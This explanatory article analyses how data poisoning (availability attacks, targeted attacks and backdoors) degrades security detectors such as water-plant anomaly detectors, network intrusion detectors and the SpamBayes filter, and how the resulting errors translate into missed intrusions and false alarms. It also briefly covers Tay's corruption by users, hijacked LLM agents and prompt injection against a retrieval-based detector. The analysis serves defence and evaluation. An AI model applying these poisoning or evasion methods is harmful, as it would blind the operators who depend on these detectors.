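# Consequences of data poisoning for deployed systems: unreliable models, missed intrusions and bypassed authentication

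## What poisoning changes and how the damage is measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the trained model makes mistakes. A spam filter, for example, learns to separate junk from ordinary mail using thousands of messages that people have already sorted. Anyone who can change those messages can change the rule the filter learns without touching the program. Researchers first showed this in computer security, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms (2006) and against a spam filter (2008). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace that history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

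### The life of one detector

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the whole path from stored readings to a working alarm for a water-treatment plant. The data come from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a testbed for security research, and cover normal operation and staged attacks. After cleaning, the main data set holds 449,919 readings of 44 process variables each, about 12% of them from attack periods.

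The detectors they study are anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data looks like and flag anything that departs from it. Engineers like this approach for plants because normal operation is easy to record and nobody has a complete collection of attacks.

To build an anomaly detector, engineers export old sensor values from the plant's historian (the database that stores them), add alarm logs and operators' notes, and mark the periods in which something was wrong. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues then split the readings into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They train the model on only the normal readings in the training set. The trained model gives each new reading an anomaly score, which rises as the reading departs from what the model learned as normal.

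The system raises an alarm when a score exceeds the decision threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold using validation data that contains correctly labelled attacks. Ozbek and colleagues pick the threshold that performs best on the validation data, freeze it, and measure the result on test data not used for any earlier choice. In a real plant, the detector would then go live, and engineers would update it from time to time with newer records.

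Corrupted data can enter at several of these steps. An intruder with access to the historian can alter stored values. Attack readings can also end up in the "normal" archive because a label is missing, the marked attack window is a few minutes off, or someone merged two exports carelessly. The corruption need not disturb the running plant, so it may go unnoticed at the time.

Poisoning can also affect validation and test data. Ozbek and colleagues keep both clean to isolate the effect on the model, and they concede that this may be optimistic. If the validation data were also corrupted, the threshold could shift along with the model, and corrupted test data could make the results misleading.

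Retraining looks to me like the most inviting entrance, since it opens again and again and often takes in data that outsiders can influence.

Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in industrial plants. Operators often retrain such detectors on data gathered during operation because the monitored signals drift, and an attacker can use that period to imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor. The retrained detector then accepts the real attack. Web security filters can be exposed in the same way. *WAPP* (2026) examines filters that learn from live traffic which requests to allow, so anyone who can send a request can contribute to the training data. Some detectors also store past examples and reuse them at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that one corrupted entry in that store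 carries over into each later version.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to mount because the attacker needs some control over training. The real incidents they list all involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. Someone also submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, and the service then misclassified the family.

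The contamination budget is the amount of corrupted data an attacker can add, which Ozbek and colleagues express as a share of the clean training data. With *N* clean records and a budget *p*, the attacker controls *pN* records, rounded down. Their full training pool holds roughly 277,000 normal readings, so a 1% budget is about 2,770 records. At 10%, the highest budget they test, injected records make up 9.09% of the pool because they also enlarge it. Budgets elsewhere in the literature are higher. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical limit at under 30% of all samples.

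### Accidents, drift and evasion

Models fail for many reasons other than poisoning. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, treats unintentional errors and duplicate records as separate risks. These differ from poisoning in intent, which can't be determined from the record itself. An attack reading filed as normal has the same effect on training whether an intruder misfiled it deliberately or an engineer did so by mistake. The experiments on the water-treatment data therefore apply to careless curation as much as to sabotage.

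Drift occurs when the conditions a model was trained on change, for example because pumps age, a company reorganises or a new kind of malware appears, and new data no longer resemble the training data. NSA's rule of thumb, that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attack, is a reasonable first guess but a poor test. One of the agency's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change. An attacker can also cause a slow decline by spreading corrupted readings over many rounds of retraining.

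In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a deployed model rather than its training data, for instance by shaping a sensor signal so that its score stays under the threshold. Retraining on clean data removes the effect of poisoned records, but it doesn't stop an input crafted to evade a model that was trained on clean data. NIST's taxonomy also treats model poisoning as a separate category, in which the attacker changes the model's internal parameters directly.

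### Three aims of a poisoner

Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall, until it is of little use. In the spam-filter attack of 2008, the designers wrote junk messages full of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block mail that people wanted. Vassilev and colleagues note that routine performance monitoring will normally reveal such damage, though the poisoned model may already be in use by then.

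Targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs or users while other behaviour stays normal. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes these attacks as particularly insidious because the system still appears to work for most users. The target can be a single file, or a group of people or events that share a feature.

A backdoor causes errors only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen. The attacker has to plant the association during training and present the trigger later. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report creating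 backdoors in network intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, with almost normal performance on clean inputs. In the water-treatment training pool, 0.001% would be fewer than three readings.

NIST lists backdoor and targeted poisoning as two separate ways of violating a model's integrity. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats the backdoor as a special case of targeted poisoning, which is simpler because both confine the error to inputs the attacker has chosen. Some cases are hard to classify. NIST files the retrained plant detector under availability poisoning, but the result it describes, real attacks that pass undetected, could just as well come from a detector that works properly on all other inputs.

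### Counting the errors

To measure the damage, researchers run the clean model and the poisoned model on the same test events and compare the results. Take an invented test of 100 events, of which 20 are attacks and 80 are harmless. Each event ends in one of four ways. For the clean detector the count is:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (20) | 16 attacks caught | 4 attacks missed |
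| Harmless event (80) | 8 false alarms | 72 harmless events passed |

Now suppose that poisoning has taught the detector to accept some attacks as normal. It catches 6 attacks and misses 14, and it raises 4 false alarms and passes 76 harmless events. The usual measures all come from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct results ÷ all events | 88% | 82% |
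| False-negative rate (FNR) | missed attacks ÷ all attacks | 20% | 70% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | false alarms ÷ all harmless events | 10% | 5% |
| Precision | attacks caught ÷ all alarms | 67% | 60% |
| F1-score | 2 × precision × share caught ÷ (precision + share caught) | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The share caught is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, or 1 minus the FNR. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of that share and precision. This kind of average stays close to the smaller of the two values, so a detector scores well only if both are high.

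Accuracy falls by only six points here, although the detector now misses most attacks. The false-positive rate improves, so an operator who judged the detector by its false alarms would think the update had helped.

The FNR is the figure to check for missed attacks, but it too can make a bad detector look good. A detector that flagged all 100 events would have an FNR of zero, a precision of 20% and an F1-score of 0.33. Ozbek and colleagues advise reading the FNR together with the F1-score because a detector may have a low FNR only by raising many false alarms.

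### From a worse model to a harmed system

The NSA warns that manipulated data can lead to "inaccurate outcomes, poor decisions, and compromised security". These effects do not always occur together.

Suppose the plant's alarm threshold is 0.5 and an attack scored 0.9 before the poisoning. If the attack now scores 0.6, the model is worse because it scores attacks closer to normal readings, but the alarm still sounds, so the decision is unchanged. If the score drops to 0.4, the alarm does not sound and the decision is worse too.

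A poisoned model may not lead to damage at the plant. Industrial anomaly detectors often work alongside monitors that follow fixed rules, which may catch what the model missed. An operator may notice the tank level, or nobody may attack while the poisoned model is in service. But a small loss of accuracy can be ruinous where the model's decision takes effect with no further check. Vassilev and colleagues write that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

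A false negative rate (FNR) of 70% describes a model's decisions on a test set. System-level harm, meaning damage outside the model such as an intrusion or lost service, also depends on how often attacks occur and how serious the consequences of each error are.

That dependence differs across the three failures examined here. If a model is judged unfit for its task, its owner can lose the service even if no attack follows, because the owner has to withdraw the model or work without it. When a detector misses an intrusion, the harm depends on what the intruder does next and on what other monitoring is in place. When an authentication system admits an impostor, that decision is usually harmful in itself, because the system was there to protect access. The matching error is measured by the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.

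## How a change in error rates becomes harm to a system

Turning a detector's error rates into counts of missed attacks and false alarms takes two more numbers. One is the number of events the system handles, *N*. The other is the base rate, *b*, which is the share of all events that really are attacks. Then:

- missed attacks = *N* × *b* × FNR
- false alarms = *N* × (1 − *b*) × FPR
- accuracy = 1 − [*b* × FNR + (1 − *b*) × FPR]

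Accuracy is 1 minus the sum of the two counts divided by *N*. Because the miss rate is multiplied by *b* in this calculation, it barely affects accuracy when attacks are rare. A program that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 1 − *b*. For example, *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which 97.47% of 3.5 million network records are harmless. A classifier that always answers "benign" would be 97.47% accurate on this data but detect no attacks.

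Getting from misses to harm takes two further quantities:

- expected harm = missed attacks × *q* × *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the other safeguards also fail after the detector misses an attack, and *c* is the average cost of a successful attack.

Some published results can't be used in these formulas. Apurba and colleagues add attack records labelled as harmless to the library of past traffic that their detector consults. At the highest dose, equal to 30% of the library's size, the F1-score falls from 0.270 to 0.167. That score is an average over ten classes, nine of which are kinds of attack, so mistaking a worm for an exploit lowers it even though the detector would raise an alarm either way. The drop shows that poisoning made classification worse, but it can't be converted into a number of additional missed attacks.

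### A million events a day

A hypothetical detector handles a million events a day, 100 of them attacks, so *b* is 0.01%. It misses 5% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless events. In case A, poisoning raises only the FNR, to 60%. In case B, it raises only the FPR, to 1.1%.

| | Clean | Case A: more misses | Case B: more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 11,000 |
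| Accuracy | 99.8995% | 99.8940% | 98.8996% |
| Precision | 8.7% | 3.8% | 0.86% |

All 55 additional missed attacks are in case A, where accuracy falls by only 0.0055 percentage points. In case B, accuracy falls by about one point, roughly 180 times as much. Precision also falls further in case B, so both metrics are misleading about which case misses more attacks.

Expected harm, as defined above, rises twelvefold in case A whatever the values of *q* and *c*, provided the poisoning doesn't change them. In case B it doesn't rise, even though somebody has to deal with 10,000 more false alarms every day, which suggests that the definition is incomplete.

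### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Even the clean detector in this example raises more than ten false alarms for every real one. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson gave the standard explanation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for healthy and sick people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick.

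Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises two real alarms and one false one a day, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share drops to 58%. But if it catches both and flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does, and that the false-positive rate must be below one in 100,000.

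Several detectors in the evaluations he reviewed had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than that. The best detectors that match known attack patterns came close to it, though he doubted that the results would carry over well to real networks.

The base rate in the million-event example is five times his, but the detector would still need a false positive rate of about one in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be real. That is roughly a tenth of the rate used in the example.

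The problem affected detectors in 2000 and still does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests programs that detect AI agents under an attacker's control. One has an AUROC of 0.879, which means it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case 88% of the time. When 2% of cases are attacks, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% are attacks, about one alert in 250 is real.

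Axelsson also calculates how far an operator can trust the absence of an alarm. When attacks are this rare, an event that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, whatever the detection rate. In the million-event example, the probability is 99.9995% for the clean detector, which misses 5% of attacks, and 99.994% in case A, where the detector misses 60%. An operator watching the screen could hardly tell the two detectors apart.

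### What each kind of error costs

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why machine learning had succeeded elsewhere but struggled in intrusion detection. They compared the consequences of errors in intrusion detection with those in other uses. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, and a spelling checker can correct many of the errors in scanned text. A spam filter can let some junk through with little harm, so its designers can tune it to avoid blocking real mail. In intrusion detection, both kinds of error do significant harm. A false alarm uses up an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can compromise an organisation's whole network.

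The harm formula therefore needs a second term, the number of false alarms multiplied by the cost of examining each one. If an examination takes five minutes, the clean detector's 1,000 false alarms take about 83 hours of work a day, or about ten people working eight-hour shifts. Case B's false alarms take about 917 hours a day, or 115 people, which is more staff than all but a few organisations would hire for this.

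How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a bank calling a customer back before a large transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine phone calls would. Checking only high-value decisions can also raise the base rate among the events checked, which increases precision.

### Whether the test resembles the traffic

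These calculations apply the FNR and FPR from a test set to live traffic. Researchers use test sets with a much higher proportion of attacks than live traffic has, because a random sample of 10,000 events from the example would contain about one attack, too few to measure a miss rate. If they report the FNR and FPR separately, anyone can easily correct for this difference by inserting a realistic *b*.

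Correcting for the base rate of attacks can change accuracy and precision substantially. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), a tree-based detector for industrial networks is 94.26% accurate on a test set in which 17% of the samples are attacks. It misses 29.5% of the attacks and flags 0.77% of the harmless samples. With the same two error rates at the base rate of the million-event example, accuracy would rise to 99.2% and precision would fall from 95% to 0.9%, while the detector would still miss 29.5% of attacks.

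Correcting for attacks and harmless events that differ from those in the test is much harder. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four kinds of detector on a standard network traffic dataset, with the threshold set for an FPR of 1%. All four caught at least 99.9% of familiar kinds of attack. Zaro then removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and to 22.8% for a transformer network. If all 100 of the day's attacks were of unfamiliar kinds, these detectors, trained on clean data, would miss between 24 and 77 of them, compared with the 60 missed in the heavily poisoned Case A.

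The false alarm rate also changed when Zaro tested three of the detectors on traffic recorded later than the training data. The FPR rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, adding 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms per million harmless events. The FPR also depends on the kind of harmless event. The agent monitor with an AUROC of 0.879 flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of those chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

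Moving a detector to a different network can be even worse. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports "very weak performance" from detectors trained on one network's data and tested on another's. The test is partly unfair because the two data sets share only seven usable features. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) found a more specific cause in industrial networks. Their detectors relied heavily on one category of network port, which was 96 and 435 times as common in attacks on the training network as in attacks on two other networks.

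Unfamiliar traffic raises total harm, because even a detector trained on clean data misses more attacks. It also limits how much harm poisoning can add, because a detector that already misses 77 of 100 unfamiliar attacks can miss at most 23 more. An experiment on familiar attacks may therefore understate the total harm and overstate the part that poisoning contributes.

The way a detector is scored can also mislead the people who use it. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, re-examined ThreaTrace, which flags suspicious processes, files and network connections. ThreaTrace's own scoring rule gives credit for alarms within two steps of a real attack, and under that rule its precision is 93.8%. Only seven of its 994 alarms (0.7%) fell on something labelled as an attack. Moon and colleagues don't claim that the labels are right, and an alarm near an attack may still help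 an analyst. But someone who plans staffing using the 93.8% figure will expect about 60 false alarms when there may be nearly a thousand.

### Attackers choose their attacks

A false negative rate (FNR) is an average over the attacks in a test set, so it gives the expected share of missed attacks only if live attacks arrive in the same mix. An attacker who knows which attacks get through will send those, and the system will then miss a larger share of attacks than it did in the test.

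Suppose the test contains 20 types of attack in equal numbers, and the clean detector misses 5% of each. Poisoning then makes the detector miss every attack of one type without affecting the other 19. The average FNR rises to 9.75%, which predicts about ten misses among the day's 100 attacks. But if the attacker sends only the type that always passes, the detector misses all 100, so the attacker-chosen error is about ten times the average error. The gap is wider with a backdoor, because the FNR on a test without the trigger is still 5%.

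This correction can raise the estimate by a factor of at most 1/FNR, because the true miss rate cannot exceed 100%. That limit is 20 for a measured FNR of 5% and less than 2 for one of 60%, so the estimate can be furthest off when the measured miss rate is low.

The evidence on how much of that room attackers can use is mixed, and the best of it comes from evasion attacks on models that were not poisoned. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, studied intrusion detectors for a car's internal network. In one attack, which switches on the reversing light, a random forest missed 258 of about 15,200 malicious messages. The researchers then changed each data byte by at most 5 on its scale of 0 to 255, using a separate model to choose the changes, and the forest missed 14,075. When they altered harmless messages in the same way to provoke false alarms,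 the number of false alarms fell from 1,824 to 1,665. An average over both kinds of message would have hidden this difference.

Zaro found almost no such effect. Zaro altered known attacks only in features that an attacker controls, and limited the changes to roughly doubling a typical value. Detection stayed between 90.9% and 99.7%, which means at most nine misses in the million-event example. Part of the difference may be that Hossain and Moriano do not guarantee that an altered message still does what the attacker wanted. If a message evades detection but no longer switches on the light, the attack has failed, so their figure probably overestimates harm. Their result also depends a good deal on the attacker's skill, since two simpler methods of altering the messages left the random forest's misses unchanged at 258.

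Many attackers don't adapt. Axelsson's list of threats begins with people who run ready-made attack scripts, and for them the average FNR is a fair guide if the test contains those scripts. It is also a fair guide when records are mislabelled by accident. In targeted poisoning, however, the attacker knows which attack the model was poisoned to miss, so the formula should use the FNR for that attack, and the average is close to irrelevant.

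Even an attacker who knows nothing about the system can benefit from repeated attempts. If the false negative rate is 5% and attempts are independent, 14 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one passes. Repetition helps less if somebody acts on the first alarm.

### Safeguards that fail together

People usually guess the factor *q* in the harm formula, and they tend to treat safeguards as independent when they do. Suppose a second safeguard misses 10% of all attacks. If its misses are independent of the detector's, it also misses 10% of the attacks that pass the detector. Then 0.5 attacks a day succeed with the clean detector and 6 a day succeed in case A.

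The safeguard misses ten attacks a day. If its misses overlap with the detector's as much as possible, all five attacks missed by the clean detector also get past the safeguard, so five succeed, ten times the estimate under independence. In case A, all ten attacks missed by the safeguard are among the 60 that the detector misses, so ten succeed, compared with six under independence. At the opposite extreme, the detector and the safeguard each catch everything the other misses, and no attacks succeed. Poisoning therefore increases successful attacks twelvefold if the misses are independent, but only doubles them if the misses overlap as much as possible.

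Those figures apply only if the poisoning reaches the detector alone. If the safeguard is trained on the same corrupted records, its miss rate rises too, and all 60 attacks could get through.

Sometimes there is no second safeguard. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined a large public collection of hand-written detection rules covering 329 attack techniques. For 84 of them, about a quarter, the collection has exactly one rule. An organisation may have other defences against these techniques, but where it doesn't, *q* is 1.

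Axelsson raises the possibility that a combination of safeguards could leave a system less secure than each alone. This can happen when the safeguards work in series. Apurba and colleagues recommend placing their detector behind a more precise filter because it raises too many false alarms by itself. If the detector examines only what the filter flags, both must catch an attack to raise an alarm. With independent miss rates of 5% and 10%, the pair misses 14.5% of attacks. The arrangement may still be worthwhile because it reduces false alarms, but poisoning either model is then enough to let attacks through undetected.

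Dependence between errors also matters within a single detector, because one intrusion often produces several events. Suppose the 100 attack events in case A come from 20 intrusions of five events each. If the detector misses each event independently with a probability of 60%, it misses all five events of an intrusion less than 8% of the time, so only one or two intrusions a day go undetected. If it instead misses every event of some intrusions and none of the others, the same 60% miss rate leaves 12 intrusions a day undetected. Targeted poisoning moves the number closer to 12 because it makes the detector miss related events together.

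### Alarms that nobody examines

The formulas count an attack as stopped once the alarm sounds, but someone still has to examine the alarm. Suppose the staff can examine 1,000 alarms a day and take them in random order. With the clean detector, they reach about 87 of the 100 attacks. In case A they reach 38, and in case B only 9. The detector in case B still flags 95 attacks, but it also raises 11,000 false alarms, so the staff never get to most of the attacks.

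This reverses the earlier ranking. Although Case B added no missed attacks, it is now the more dangerous case unless staff can examine about 4,700 alarms a day. The large fall in accuracy is therefore a better warning than it seemed, because of the number of alarms rather than missed detections. The figure of nine assumes that staff examine alarms in random order, so it is pessimistic for operators who sort alarms by score or group duplicates.

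Staff may also stop paying attention before they run out of time. Axelsson thinks most operators would not tolerate even a 50% share of false alarms, and the share is far higher in every column of the million-event table. His evidence comes from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, and he says that nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. He also recalls old advice to burglars to tamper with an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could use case B poisoning in the same way, to prepare for an ordinary attack.

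Real workloads can be heavier than the example's. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to thirteen a day, were true attacks.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. As a middle course, it proposes rules for how long organisations should wait before responding. Waiting saves work on false alarms, but it also gives a real intruder more time, which raises *c*.

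More often, analysts narrow the rule that caused the noise. In the rule collection that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times over nine years and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later, and exclusions on the only rule covering an attack technique lasted just as long as the rest. An attacker can easily satisfy many of them. Of the exclusions based on a file's path, 64.1% apply to any program with the right filename, and using that name requires no special privileges.

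Those exclusions came from everyday noise in hand-written rules, and nobody has shown the same pattern after poisoning. But if operators respond to a poisoned model's false alarms in the same way, a temporary rise in the false positive rate becomes a lasting rise in the false negative rate, because retraining on clean data would repair the model but leave the exclusions in place.

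## When a poisoned model is judged unfit for its task

Whether a model should stay in service depends on how it is used as well as how many errors it makes. A detector that misses 20% of attacks may be useful as an extra check but disastrous as a plant's only one. Somebody has to decide beforehand how many errors are too many for the task, and a poisoned model is unreliable if it exceeds that limit.

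### Requirements and who sets them

A task requirement specifies a metric, a threshold, a test set and someone entitled to decide, as in "At least 90% accuracy on the March test set, or the security manager takes the detector out of service." Nobody could prove that a poisoned model breaches "The detector must be accurate", because it specifies none of these.

A clean model's margin is the gap between its score and the threshold. Poisoning makes the model unfit only if it lowers the score by more than that margin. Ramirez and colleagues describe a label-flipping attack that multiplied the error on three standard data sets by 6.0, 4.5 and 2.8. If the task requires 90% accuracy, a model whose error rises sixfold from 1% to 6% is still fit, but one whose error rises from 3% to 18% is not.

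Chance also affects the verdict when a model scores close to the pass mark. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, its score on *n* random test records typically differs from *a* by about √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). For 90% accuracy and 1,000 records, that is roughly one percentage point, so a model that scores 90.5% against a pass mark of 90% could easily fail on a second sample.

Different parties can judge a poisoned model unfit for its task. An auditor, a customer or a public authority can make a formal finding by comparing the model's measured performance with a written requirement. A developer's release test can block a retrained model before anyone uses it, so the previous version stays in place and the only consequence may be a delay. Users who notice too many mistakes stop relying on the system without formally testing it, and they may not come back after a repair. A developer can also withdraw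 a deployed model without relying on an accuracy score, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to put part of the task requirement in writing, by declaring accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The official text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, also requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data, which the article explicitly calls data poisoning.

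Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical accuracy threshold. The provider chooses the level, and an outsider who challenges it has to argue about what is appropriate. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, therefore lists choosing accuracy thresholds among the points that require judgement in context. The guide also includes an item on alerting humans when performance drops.

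That alert matters because a declared accuracy comes from a past test. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* defines accuracy as performance on a distinct evaluation data set, so a provider who declared 97% accuracy at release has to measure again to learn whether a later, poisoned update still reaches it. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, providers of high-risk systems must keep a monitoring system and plan after release.

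Article 15's requirements do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product laws listed in Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a guide for businesses, those dates hold whether or not the technical standards are ready. High-risk systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Routine retraining may well not count as a significant change. If it doesn't, a detector installed in 2026 could take in poisoned data for years without Article 15 ever applying to it.

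Many of the systems discussed here may fall outside the article. The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include safety components in critical infrastructure and remote biometric identification. An ordinary spam filter resembles neither. The status of a detector in a water plant depends largely on whether its provider intends it to prevent risks to the health and safety of people or property, because the 2026 amendment defines a safety function by that intention.

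### Four detectors for connected devices

In April 2026, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues concluded in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* that poisoning undermines the "deployment readiness" of intrusion detectors for connected devices. They set no threshold for readiness, so readers have to choose their own.

They used three public collections of network traffic. CICIoT2023 holds about a million records from 105 devices and covers 33 types of attack. Edge-IIoTset has 2.2 million records and covers 14 types of attack on industrial devices. N-BaIoT comes from devices infected with the Mirai and Bashlite botnets, and they used about a million of its records.

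On each collection they trained a random forest, a gradient boosting model (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones), a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features) and a deep neural network. They then corrupted the data in four ways and retrained every model. They gave records the wrong labels (label flipping), altered malicious records to resemble harmless traffic (feature impersonation), injected extreme values and, in a separate test, added fabricated abnormal records.

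Label flipping did the most damage, cutting accuracy by up to 40%, with the largest losses in logistic regression and the neural network. The two tree-based models were less affected but still had "notable performance losses". Feature impersonation sharply hurt logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023 but had little effect on the other two datasets. Extreme values also hurt those two models most on CICIoT2023, while fabricated records did milder damage, mainly to logistic regression.

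Wulnye and colleagues give the other poisoned scores only as charts and don't report what share of the data they corrupted, so an operator can't learn from the experiment how much poisoning a detector would withstand. The clean scores are precise, though. The table compares them with two invented requirements, an accuracy of 90% and an F1-score of 80%, to show how far each model's scores could fall before missing them.

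| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Margin over 90% | Clean F1-score | Margin over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIoT2023 | Random forest | 99.29% | +9.29 | 74.24% | −5.76 |
| CICIoT2023 | Gradient boosting | 99.06% | +9.06 | 71.06% | −8.94 |
| CICIoT2023 | Logistic regression | 83.88% | −6.12 | 53.89% | −26.11 |
| N-BaIoT | Gradient boosting | 99.96% | +9.96 | 99.91% | +19.91 |
| N-BaIoT | Random forest | 91.54% | +1.54 | 88.20% | +8.20 |
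| N-BaIoT | Logistic regression | 90.30% | +0.30 | 85.35% | +5.35 |

On Edge-IIoTset the neural network and both tree-based models scored close to 99% or above.

On CICIoT2023, the random forest easily meets the accuracy requirement but fails the F1-score requirement even before poisoning. On N-BaIoT it meets both, but losing 1.6 points of accuracy would make it fail, while gradient boosting could lose six times as much and still pass. A model that a paper calls "more robust" loses less under poisoning, but it may still fall below the requirement. The 40% loss would take any of these detectors below either requirement.

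Comparisons using measured amounts of poisoned data are only available outside intrusion detection. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measures the effect of flipping labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The clean scores below are the poisoned scores plus the reported drops.

| Share of labels flipped | Logistic regression | Random forest |
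|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.05% | 94.75% |
| 5% | 87.65% | 94.20% |
| 10% | 85.90% | 94.40% |
| 20% | 83.00% | 94.00% |

If a model must score at least 90%, logistic regression fails at the smallest poisoning dose, while the random forest passes at every dose. If the requirement is 85%, logistic regression still passes at a 10% dose. If it is 94.5%, the random forest fails at every dose, even though poisoning lowers its score by less than a point. The random forest also scores higher at a 10% dose than at 5%, which suggests that differences this small are partly due to chance.

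The choice of metric can make a useless model look resistant to poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested detectors that update with each new record of device traffic. One of them, a Hoeffding tree, scored 94.2% both on clean data and after they flipped 40% of the labels. The tree had apparently learned nothing that poisoning could damage. Its precision of 88.8% and F1-score of 91.4% are what a program would get by giving the same answer for every record, if 94.2% of the records belonged to one class and the scores were averages weighted by class size. Such a program's precision would be 0.942 × 0.942, or about 0.89.

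Another of their detectors, which used bagging, had a clean accuracy of 89.8% and a precision of 92.8%, so it did tell the classes apart to some extent. It would fail an accuracy requirement of 90%, which the tree would pass. But the tree would fail a requirement to recognise at least half the records in each class.

Whether a model is judged unfit also depends on the test conditions. Nwokoye and colleagues tried a defence that trains on extra, deliberately corrupted copies of the data. With it, one detector scored 90.6% when every label was flipped and 11.2% when none was. The defence may have worked best under total corruption because flipping a flipped label in two-class data restores it. Someone who tested only under the strongest attack would approve a detector that performs badly when no labels are flipped.

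### The SpamBayes filter

Users of a spam filter seldom have a written requirement for it. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed how a stranger could make SpamBayes, a free filter then downloaded more than 700,000 times, useless to its users.

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on the mail it has learned from:

- word score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

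It then adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen and combines the scores of the most informative words into one score for the whole message. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

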